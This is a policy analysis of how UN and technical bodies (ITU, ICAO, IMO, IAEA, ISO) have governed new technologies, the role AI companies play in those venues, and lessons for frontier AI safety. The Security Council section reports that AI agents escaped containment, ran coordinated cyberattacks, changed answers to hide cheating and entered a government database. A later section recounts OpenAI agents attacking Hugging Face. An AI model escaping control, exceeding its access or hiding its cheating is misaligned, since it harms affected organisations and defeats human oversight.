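The Panel compares AI unfavourably with aviation and medicines, where independent assessment is standard. ICAO leaves the safety certification of new aircraft designs to national and regional regulators, chiefly the American and European ones, and other countries largely rely on their work. ICAO's expert panels and auditors also draw heavily on national regulators. An international body could therefore set safety standards for AI with a small staff if strong national regulators already existed.

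Regulators can also lose their independence from the companies they supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI testers are in a weaker position because they depend on developers for access as well as information.

The IAEA does more of the work itself. It began in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. It now spends well over €100 million a year on safeguards and has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. It still relies heavily on its members. The Los Alamos laboratory in the United States has trained IAEA inspectors in measuring nuclear material since 1980, and about 20 laboratories in member states analyse samples for the agency. The IAEA can send material from one site to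 several of these laboratories without telling them where it came from. If their results match, the inspected state cannot easily claim that a hostile laboratory invented them.

Both agencies started with knowledge that governments already had. Physicists in national programmes knew how much plutonium a bomb needed and how to weigh it, and the quantity has not changed since. No comparable number exists for AI. The computing power used in training is the usual proxy, but it becomes less informative as developers learn to get more from each chip. What a model can do also depends on the tools its user connects to it, so the Panel recommends evaluating the whole deployed system rather than the model alone.

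### What an AI agency would need first

A UN agency could not judge frontier models until several governments had capable institutes whose results agreed, and perhaps two or three governments have such institutes today. The Panel suggests regional institutes and secondments of technical staff to regulators, which would give more countries people who can at least understand a test report. If a UN agency hired its own testers now, it would have to compete with developers, which can pay several times a UN salary.

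An international tester would also need a legal right to examine models. Most institutes rely on developers' consent. The main exception is the EU, where the AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them since August 2026. The tester would also depend on the developer's home government. According to Tucker and colleagues, an American export-control order in June 2026 made Anthropic switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Anyone testing either model in Geneva would have had to stop.

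Security would be a large expense too. A model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are worth billions to a competitor or a hostile state, and developers would be right to worry about sending them to an organisation with 194 members. Testers could work on the company's own servers, but then the company might see which questions they asked. The IAEA has faced a similar conflict between access and secrecy for decades, and has settled it with detailed agreements about what inspectors may see and take away.

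The easiest improvement would be to connect the bodies that already exist, which would require no new treaty or laboratory. The General Assembly's resolution allows the Panel to consult outside experts, so it could ask the institutes to brief it on unpublished tests and then tell all 193 governments, in general terms, whether it found the results worrying. The institutes would need the developers' permission, though, since they usually test under confidentiality agreements, and the American institute answers to a government that voted against the Panel's appointment.

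## How AI companies take part

Almost everywhere, outside testers need a developer's consent to test its models, so it matters which venues developers attend and what they can do there. Companies have no vote in any of the venues compared here. But in a technical body, the people who draft a text often have more influence than those who approve it, and at a summit, a chief executive can make a case directly to presidents.

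### Joining the ITU

The ITU has separate arms for radio, standards and development, and companies join each one separately. Applicants need their home government's approval, which some governments give in advance to all comers. Washington or Beijing could therefore, in principle, keep its own developers out. These were the terms in the standards arm before the Doha conference:

| Category | Annual fee (CHF) | Rights | Limits |
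|---|---|---|---|
| Sector Member | 31,800 | Propose topics and draft standards in any study group, chair groups, comment during approval | No vote |
| Associate | 10,600, or 3,975 for small companies | Propose and draft in one study group | No part in approval |
| Academia | 3,975, or half that from developing countries | Propose and draft in all three arms | No part in approval |

Sector Members have the most influence in the fast approval route for technical standards, where they help decide when a draft is ready and can object to it during the last call. Outside this route, states alone decide. Some companies get closer to those decisions by lending staff to their government's delegation, as China Telecom appears to have done for the Asia-Pacific proposal on AI safety in 2024.

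Microsoft and Google have belonged to the ITU for years, but mostly for its work on radio spectrum, video compression and cloud computing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic visibly takes part in its study groups. The CHF 31,800 membership fee can't be what keeps frontier developers away, since it is probably less than many of their engineers earn in a month. Telecoms operators, equipment makers and research institutes do most of the drafting on AI, and Chinese organisations such as Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile and China Telecom are especially active.

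Telecoms companies have a reason to attend because their equipment has to work with everyone else's. Chinese companies have further reasons. Some Chinese cities pay firms that lead an international standard, and many developing countries, where these firms sell a lot of equipment, use ITU standards when they decide what to buy. A frontier developer gains neither compatibility nor sales by attending, because its customers reach the model through an ordinary internet connection and don't ask whether it meets an ITU Recommendation.

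Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative on model testing at the AI for Good summit in July 2026. It asks organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating foundation models. If the ITU later turned that work into a standard without input from American developers, who have most of the strongest models, the standard would reflect how Chinese institutions test models, and those developers could ignore it.

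### The facial-recognition standards

The best-known warning about company influence at the ITU came from the Financial Times in December 2019. It reported on leaked drafts in which ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua proposed standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. One draft listed facial features that a system should be able to store, including race and skin colour. The drafts also described uses such as police finding a person in a crowd and employers checking attendance. According to the newspaper, Chinese companies had made every ITU submission on surveillance technology in the previous three years, and about half of them had become standards.

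Global Partners Digital, a British human rights organisation, argued that the drafts went beyond technical specifications and amounted to policy on how governments should use surveillance. Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, pointed out that hardly any experts on human rights or data protection attend the ITU's standards meetings. Charities pay the same sector membership fee as Huawei, although the ITU can waive it for some international non-profits. Outsiders generally cannot read the drafts.

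The ITU usually answers such criticism by saying that its members write the standards and nobody has to use them. Both points are true, but a voluntary standard can still shape what a ministry buys if the ministry has no experts of its own. Other participants reacted slowly. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council asked for a study of technical standards, and in 2023 the UN human rights office urged standards bodies to be more open and to consider human rights in their work. The EU's 2022 standards strategy aimed to get more European experts into the meetings. The United States had meanwhile made its own position harder by putting Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019. Some American companies stopped sending engineers to meetings where Huawei was present because they feared that sharing technology there would break the rules. The Commerce Department clarified in June 2020 that they could take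 part.

Nothing in the case suggests that the Chinese companies broke a rule. They attended, wrote drafts and waited for objections. Any government could have asked for the slower approval route and blocked the drafts there. About half the proposals were still approved, which suggests that few governments were watching closely. The same could happen with a standard for testing frontier models. A developer that wrote the first draft could choose tests that its own models passed, and most delegations would lack the knowledge to notice what was missing.

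### The standards bodies that developers prefer

AI developers do much of their formal standards work in SC 42, a joint committee that ISO and IEC created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, such as the American National Standards Institute and the British Standards Institution. Company employees make up much of the national committee that decides how each body votes, and they also draft texts in the international working groups. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, so one country cannot block it.

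The committee's main product for developers is ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for how organisations should manage their AI systems. Accredited auditors can certify companies against it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have obtained certificates for at least some of their services, and business customers increasingly ask for one. ITU Recommendations on AI offer no comparable certification. Companies that work through the committee also avoid the diplomacy of the ITU, where a dispute between two foreign ministries can delay a text on software. US administrations of both parties have favoured industry-led standards bodies, which probably matters too.

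The ISO/IEC committee has some of the problems people see at the ITU. Chinese organisations are also active there, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei, although ANSI ran the secretariat. Charities and small countries struggle to send people to either body. Because the certificate covers how a company is managed, a company could hold it and still release a dangerous model.

Developers have moved faster on agents outside both organisations. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol, a widely used method of connecting models to outside tools, to a new foundation it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. By the time the ITU announced its Focus Group on Agentic AI seven months later, much of the software its standards would have to fit was already in use. The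 ITU could still add something the companies have less reason to build, such as a way for a foreign government to find out who operates an agent, but it would need the companies' engineers to make it work.

### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

In September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting of ministers on AI during the General Assembly's high-level week. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France justified the meeting on the grounds that AI makes it easier to get knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber operations that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Companies had spoken to the Council before. Anthropic's Jack Clark did so in 2023, and Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence*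 (2024) listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as an expected speaker in December 2024.

The four people who briefed the Council were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had also been expected, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), which cited Reuters on the day of the meeting. Reports from the meeting don't mention either company speaking. All three companies that spoke are American, the reverse of the pattern in the ITU's study groups.

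Bengio was the most critical of the industry. He told the Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed answers to hide their cheating, and "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the developers' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying the race results from their own choices. He asked for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

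Altman said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, quick and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new threats. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

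Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council by video and called AI the most important global security issue. He wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. He said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each release was safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

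OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, that July. He wanted developers to share the full record of what their agents do, and he suggested making this mandatory. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about only a few companies and countries having it, and he warned against using science-fiction images to argue about the technology. He proposed more open-source AI, which would help Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. But he asked for agents' records because he had needed them.

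Britain and the United States drew opposite conclusions from the companies' warnings. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore them "because they are right", and promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. Kratsios replied for the United States that worries about control did not justify pausing development or creating new global governance, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. He urged governments to build up their own expertise and institutions and to share best practice with each other, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, backed stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but warned against exclusive technology blocs and promoted open-source models.

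The meeting was a briefing, in which Council members make statements but take no decision. Two of the leading American developers did go on record there as wanting common international standards, which their own government opposes creating through new global bodies. Altman didn't need the Council to gain access to the two most important governments. The next evening he attended a White House dinner with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

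### Seats in Geneva

Companies have a much smaller role in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can send written submissions, speak in sessions open to all kinds of participants, and sit in the same hall as the 193 governments, as can civil society groups and universities. The two ambassadors who chair the Dialogue write up its results, and companies have no say in negotiating the resolutions that set its terms. Because the Dialogue makes no rules, companies currently lose little by having a limited role.

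The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission brings company executives together with national leaders. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it on 2 July 2026 with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and the ITU's Secretary-General. It has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list among them the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft, James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission chose to prioritise the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

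The commission gives the ITU closer contact with frontier developers than its study groups have. Commissioners can promise money, models or training without working on standards. But the ITU's members did not give the commission authority over standards, and its priority has little to do with frontier safety. People who want the ITU to work on safety could use this contact to ask the companies for engineers, who would help the study groups more than further pledges would.

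### Lunch at Évian

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, executives from six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce) and several startups joined the leaders for a working lunch on 17 June 2026. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The official theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to WOKV, an American radio station. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. But *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), written the day before the lunch, identifies one precedent, a session with internet executives at the 2011 summit in Deauville, which France also hosted.

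Companies have met ministers at AI summits since Bletchley, and in Seoul in 2024 they made their own safety commitments. At Évian they met the G7 leaders as a group. Kirton supports inviting them because no G7 leader is an expert on AI and all of the leaders had just learned from Anthropic's Mythos model how vulnerable their cybersecurity was. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed there for joint regulation of advanced AI, and Altman said that safety should not be left to technology companies (Newsday, 2026).

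There is little reporting on what the executives asked for. The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted a news report, quotes an OpenAI briefing in which Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. The same report relies on one unnamed person for Amodei's proposals, which included structured access to frontier models, cooperation on cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. Excluding China from this trade is a geopolitical aim as well as a safety measure, and no UN venue could adopt it.

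The American export-control order against Anthropic's newest models was only five days old, and the company was still negotiating with the Trump administration. Amodei was asking for international cooperation on access to models while his own government was deciding who could use Anthropic's.

The leaders discussed supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, and adopted nine declarations. The commitments that dealt most with product design concerned children, for instance that chatbots should adapt their language to a child's age. Despite Altman's direct access to leaders, the talks had not yet produced the common tests or international forum he asked for.

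### What the companies add, and what they could distort

The main argument for including developers is that they have information others lack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in its timeline of the July attack, and OpenAI had its own records from the systems where the agents started. Without both sets of records, a government investigator could describe the damage but not explain how the agents got out. Developers also know which tests have become too easy for their models, often months before anyone publishes on the subject, so a venue that excluded them would write rules for outdated models.

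The common argument that a venue needs the companies for leverage is less convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise good behaviour, but they can't bind their competitors, and their promises last only as long as management wants to keep them. Governments already have leverage over developers within their reach, as Washington's June order against Anthropic showed, and they can use it without inviting chief executives to take part.

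The opposite argument is that companies sitting as equals will write their own rules. Altman's and Amodei's remarks in New York partly support this. Both asked for common standards and incident reporting, which would also bind their competitors and reassure customers. In the published accounts, neither joined Bengio in asking the Council for licensing, which would let a public authority block a model's release, though Altman had suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. But Amodei also asked for evaluations by states, which Anthropic could fail, so self-interest is not the whole explanation.

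Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. In those industries, manufacturers supply data and engineers to the bodies that write the rules, but a public authority can refuse approval. Manufacturers can still capture that authority, as the 737 MAX crashes showed, so it also needs experts who can tell when a manufacturer leaves something out.

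The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models shows how this might work for frontier AI. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted the code, and about a thousand participants commented on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. When the code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta is still bound by the AI Act and, like any company that does not sign, must show in some other way that it complies. The UN could borrow the drafting method fairly easily, for example by asking members of the Scientific Panel to write a common incident form with comments from developers, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act to apply to a company that refuses to use the form.

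## How the technical agencies have handled fast-moving technologies

The ITU, ICAO and the IMO have all had to write rules for fast-changing technologies that companies were already building or selling, and their record is some guide to what they could do about frontier AI. The table compares eight cases. "Work began" is the year an agency or its partners formally took up the problem. Users had usually met the problem earlier, so these dates make the agencies look slightly quicker to respond than they were.

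| Case | Work began | First international rule | What it bound | Who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official network protocols (OSI) | 1977 | 1984 | Nobody, though some governments required it in their own purchases | Few networks |
| Revised telecommunications treaty | 2006 | 2012 | States that ratified it | 89 states signed and 55 of those present did not |
| "New IP" | 2019 | None | – | – |
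| Third-generation mobile (3G) | 1985 | 1992 for spectrum, 2000 for technology | States on spectrum, nobody on technology | Nearly all operators |
| 5G technology | 2012 | 2021 | Nobody | Nearly all operators |
| Drones | 2005 | 2012 | States, for international flights | Most drones fly under national rules |
| Autonomous ships | 2017 | 2026 | Nobody until 2032 at the earliest | Too early to tell |
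| Carbon price for shipping | About 2010 | None | – | – |

### The official protocols that lost to the internet

In the mid-1970s, computers from different manufacturers could not easily exchange data. In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of protocols, or rules for communication between computers. The ITU's standards arm, then called the CCITT, joined the work, and the two published the overall design in 1984. By then, researchers funded by the US military had built a rival set, TCP/IP, and their own network had been using it since January 1983.

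The US government required OSI in federal network purchases from 1990, and several European governments had similar policies. But OSI's committees had to satisfy both telephone monopolies, which wanted the network to keep track of each connection, and computer makers, many of which wanted a simpler network that only passed packets along. The standards allowed both designs, with many options inside each, so two products could comply with OSI and still fail to connect.

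The specifications for TCP/IP were free, and from 1983 a version of Unix that many universities already ran included working TCP/IP software. By the time OSI products reached the market, buyers could join a large TCP/IP network that was growing every month. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

The ITU did not design the internet, but some pieces of OSI survived because they were useful on it. For example, X.509, an ITU standard from 1988, still defines the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers.

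### Dubai, New IP and the treaty dispute of 2026

The ITU's members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on connections and payments between national telephone networks. By then, competition had replaced most of the state monopolies that the treaty was written for. Russia and several Arab states wanted the new version to cover the internet, which the United States and most European governments opposed.

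The final text was fairly mild. One new article asked states to try to keep networks secure, and another to try to limit unsolicited bulk messages. The treaty also said it did not deal with content, and a separate non-binding resolution invited governments to discuss internet policy at the ITU. Opponents replied that nobody can filter spam without looking at content, and that the resolution would give the ITU a foothold in running the internet.

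The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had promised to work by consensus. Near the end of the negotiations, Iran called for a vote on a preamble clause on states' access to telecommunications services, and the clause passed 77 to 33. The United States, the United Kingdom and others then said they would not sign. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including China, Russia and Brazil. The new treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that ratified it, while the rest still apply the 1988 version. Few users noticed the split, because operators arrange most international traffic through commercial contracts.

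In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese mobile operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to work on "New IP", a successor to the protocol that carries all internet traffic. They argued that the existing internet could not guarantee the speed and reliability that holographic calls or remote surgery would need. Critics noticed that the design included a way for the network to cut off traffic to or from a particular address, which a government could use for censorship. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body of engineers that maintains the current protocols, answered in 2020 that they could evolve to meet these needs. European governments and the United States also objected. No ITU study group adopted the plan, though some of its ideas returned under other names.

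The Dubai dispute resurfaced at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in November 2026, fourteen years after Dubai. CircleID reported that some governments proposed reopening the treaty, while others wanted to end the ITU's review of it, which has continued since Dubai. Regional groups also submitted competing amendments on internet governance, according to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*. The Council of the EU had decided in June to oppose both a new treaty conference and any substantive revision. The ITU did not give the outcome of the dispute in its closing announcement, and the Final Acts are still not public.

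### Radio spectrum and mobile phones

The ITU's record on radio is far better. In the early 1900s, Marconi company operators refused to exchange messages with ships that carried rival equipment, which was dangerous at sea. Governments met in Berlin in 1903, and in 1906 they agreed on a treaty that required coastal stations to accept messages from ships whatever radio system the ships used. That treaty grew into the Radio Regulations, which the ITU took over in the 1930s and still bind practically every state.

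The ITU began studying a worldwide mobile phone system in 1985, and a 1992 conference set aside frequencies for what became 3G. The ITU had hoped for a single technology, but American, European, Japanese and Chinese interests backed different ones, and in 2000 it approved five. Operators converged on one family of technology only with 4G, largely because of a body outside the ITU.

That body is 3GPP, a partnership that regional standards organisations formed in 1998 and that now unites seven of them, from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Its participants are mostly engineers from equipment makers, chip companies and operators. For 5G the division of labour went like this:

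1. The ITU's members agreed on a broad vision in 2015, and the ITU published minimum requirements in 2017, such as a peak download speed of 20 gigabits per second.
2. 3GPP wrote the specifications, finishing the first full version in 2018, and submitted them to the ITU as a candidate.
3. Independent evaluation groups, many of them from universities and industry associations, checked the candidates against the requirements.
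4. The ITU approved the technologies that passed in February 2021.

South Korean and American operators launched 5G in April 2019, almost two years before the official approval. Much the same had happened with 4G. In October 2010 the ITU announced that only two technologies, neither yet on sale, qualified as 4G. Operators were already advertising other networks as 4G, and that December the ITU conceded that the term could apply to those too.

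The delay did little harm. The phones already worked because manufacturers had agreed on the specifications among themselves, and governments had the spectrum rules they needed. The ITU contributed the frequencies, a target for engineers, and an endorsement that regulators in developing countries could rely on. The Council of the EU wants the same arrangement for 6G, with the ITU developing the framework in close collaboration with 3GPP.

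### Drones

The Chicago Convention has covered pilotless aircraft since 1944, when Article 8 barred them from flying over another country without its permission. ICAO began working on modern drones in 2005 and adopted its first rules for them in 2012. A drone on an international flight needed an airworthiness certificate, a certified operator and a licensed pilot, much like an airliner.

The standards that set out what those certificates involve took far longer. ICAO adopted the licensing rules for remote pilots in 2018. According to Freight News, the next set took effect in July 2021 and covers the certification of the aircraft and of the ground stations from which pilots fly them. Rules for operators followed in 2024. *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, in ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, gives 26 November 2026 as the date from which states have to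 apply them. That date is 21 years after the work began.

The rules were already up for revision by then, as the ICAO Council's agenda for early 2026 included a first amendment to the operators' standards, according to a document from the Council of the EU (2026). Some basic legal questions are also unsettled. In late October 2026, ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed that it needed to keep studying how the Chicago Convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board, as ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026) reports. One aim is to avoid inconsistent national rules.

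But drone rules were a patchwork long before then. Most drones never cross a border, so ICAO's standards for international flights do not apply to them. The United States opened a drone register in December 2015, and nearly 300,000 owners signed up in the first 30 days. It adopted rules for small commercial drones in 2016, and common EU rules applied from the end of 2020. Ambitious flights also still need national approval. In November 2026 the US aviation regulator cleared the company Skyways to fly a drone beyond its pilot's sight from Louisiana to a Shell oil platform in the Gulf (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

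An informal group of national aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, did more than ICAO to limit the differences between national drone rules. It began in 2007 without a treaty or the power to bind anyone. Its main product is a step-by-step method for judging the risk of a particular drone flight, based on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the number of people below. The EU's aviation regulator accepted the method in 2019, and many other countries have since used or adapted it.

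### Autonomous ships

The IMO began its work on autonomous ships in 2017 by checking which of its treaties assume that a ship has people on board. It finished this review in May 2021, and the meaning of "master" and "crew" was among the hardest questions (IMO 2021). In 2022, it planned to have a voluntary code for these ships in the second half of 2024 and a mandatory one in force on 1 January 2028 (Cain and Orford 2022, *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS code*).

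The dates for both the voluntary and mandatory versions of the code slipped. The IMO adopted the voluntary code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) now gives 1 January 2032 for the mandatory version. Several governments thought this date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee's working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it as the target.

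If the IMO adopts the mandatory code in mid-2030, tacit acceptance will account for only 18 months of a 15-year process. The same committee meeting approved changes to the rules on lifeboats and other life-saving equipment, and those changes will be in force by January 2028. Working out what the rule should be takes most of the time, and for a new technology it can take well over a decade.

Meanwhile, the Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian container ship designed for autonomous operation, entered commercial service in April 2022, according to Haynes Boone's *Autonomous vessels recent developments*. In January 2026 the 135-metre Genbu began carrying containers between Kobe and Tokyo with a system that can sail without human intervention in designated waters, according to the Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships*. Japan had certified an autonomous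 passenger ferry the month before, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). The IMO's new code covers only cargo ships, so it would not apply to the ferry even if it were mandatory.

All three ships operate on domestic routes, where one government can approve the vessel and is responsible for the waters it sails through. This is probably why the lack of an international rule has done little harm so far.

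Two features of the code could be useful for AI. Part of it is goal-based, meaning it sets a result and leaves the method to the builder. A goal-based rule might require a ship to detect other vessels as reliably as a human lookout would, without naming the sensors. Such a rule lasts longer than a list of equipment, but it needs inspectors who can judge whether a new method works. The code also starts with an "experience-building phase", in which governments try the voluntary version and report back before the IMO makes anything compulsory. The IMO's committee ran out of time to design this phase in May and postponed the work to December. Some delegations warned that many developing countries lack the staff to oversee such ships at all.

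### The IMO's carbon price

Rules for drones and autonomous ships were slow to develop mainly because the work was difficult. The IMO had a finished text on carbon pricing, but governments stopped it.

The agency had regulated ships' emissions before. In 2011 it adopted energy-efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5, with China and Saudi Arabia among the five, and the standards took effect in 2013. Governments were also discussing a price on emissions by then, but they set the idea aside for several years. They returned to it after agreeing in 2023 that international shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, should reach net zero by or around 2050.

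The draft Net-Zero Framework of April 2025 would have set a basic and a stricter target for cutting emissions from ships' fuel between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units" at a price that depended on how far it fell short. The money would have gone to a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

After the adjournment of October 2025, the IMO's Net-Zero Framework seemed to be recovering through most of 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke on it at a meeting that ended on 1 May. The IMO's Secretary-General said afterwards that members were "back on track" but had to rebuild trust (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*, 2026). The framework survived another round of talks in September largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero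 Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In a submission to the IMO, the United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead, in which liquefied natural gas would count as an alternative fuel (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

The adoption session that governments had tentatively scheduled for 4 December 2026 never met. The outline they agreed instead is weaker, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at some later date, and it gives no figures. It also lets companies comply by investing in decarbonisation projects, which a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed. Because those investments could earn a return, a shipowner might profit from missing the target.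 Tonga warned that the outline only delayed the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister raised the possibility of taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

Negotiations resume in April 2027 on the new outline, and Gao reports that governments will not go back to the 2025 text. Compliance would begin in 2030 at the earliest.

The opponents were a minority. Carbon Brief lists the EU, China, Brazil and the small island states among the framework's supporters, and the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries backed its core design. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed because companies need to know the rules before they order ships that will sail for decades. The IMO had a binding treaty to amend, a detailed text, broad support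 and an industry asking for certainty, but it still could not act over US opposition, which it had not faced in 2011.

### What the successes had in common

Four conditions seem to matter: a shared need for products to work together, an industry body that does the drafting, a treaty already in place, and little conflict over values or money.

| Case | Need to work together | Industry drafting | Existing treaty | Conflict | Result |
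|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile generations | Strong | Yes | Yes, for spectrum | Moderate, over whose technology | Near-universal use |
| OSI | Strong | Partly | No | Moderate, over design | Lost to TCP/IP |
| Dubai treaty | Weak | No | Yes | High | Split |
| Drones | Weak so far | Partly | Yes | Low | Rules after 7 to 21 years |
| Autonomous ships | Weak so far | Partly | Yes | Low | Voluntary code after 9 years |
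| Shipping carbon price | Some | No | Yes | High | Stalled |
| Frontier AI safety | Weak, except for agents | Little | No | High | – |

These judgments are rough, and with so few cases any pattern could be partly luck. But a treaty alone clearly isn't enough, since the agency had one in most of the disappointing cases. The mobile generations met all the conditions to some degree, and frontier AI safety is the weakest case in the table.

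Companies follow most ITU standards because their products have to connect with one another, which isn't true of safety tests. AI agents do have this need because they have to work with other companies' software. But the contest between OSI and TCP/IP suggests that a shared need guarantees only that some standard will win, usually one with working software. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol now has a head start like the one TCP/IP had in the mid-1980s. The ITU would do better to supply a missing part, as it did with X.509, than to design a rival protocol.

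A standard for identifying agents seems to be the obvious missing part, but other governments might object to it as they did to New IP. A system that traces an agent to its operator could also help a government trace the people who use agents, or block the ones it dislikes. Delegates who remember the New IP argument over cutting off addresses would look for those capabilities first. The standard would have a better chance of being accepted if it identified the company that runs an agent but not the company's individual customers.

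Conflicting national rules can also create demand for a common one. The EU has charged ships for their emissions since 2024, and the International Chamber of Shipping wants an IMO charge to replace regional ones so that owners do not pay twice. The EU also tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions in 2012, and ICAO agreed on a global offsetting scheme four years later, partly to head off such measures. AI developers that have to report the same incident to several governments on different forms may come to want a single form, which an agency could help to write. But the shipping case shows that an industry's wish for one rule doesn't count for much if the most powerful government involved opposes it.

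The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, is the nearest equivalent to 3GPP for frontier safety. It publishes guidance on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities. It has no counterpart to 3GPP's Chinese and European partners, and its members have different incentives. Mobile companies send their best engineers to 3GPP because they earn royalties when a standard uses their patents, and they check rivals' proposals closely because they will have to build them. AI companies would earn no royalties from a safety test, and in drafting one they would be writing limits on their own products.

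The drone regulators may therefore be a better model than 3GPP. They were public officials with technical knowledge who needed a method for their own work, and other countries adopted it because it saved them from inventing one. The international network of AI safety institutes could develop methods for frontier AI in the same way, and the ITU or ISO could turn them into formal standards once several governments had used them. This would be slower than letting companies write the tests, but the results would be harder to dismiss as self-serving. The drone regulators took 12 years to get from their first meeting to the EU's acceptance of their method, and AI institutes would have to be much quicker.

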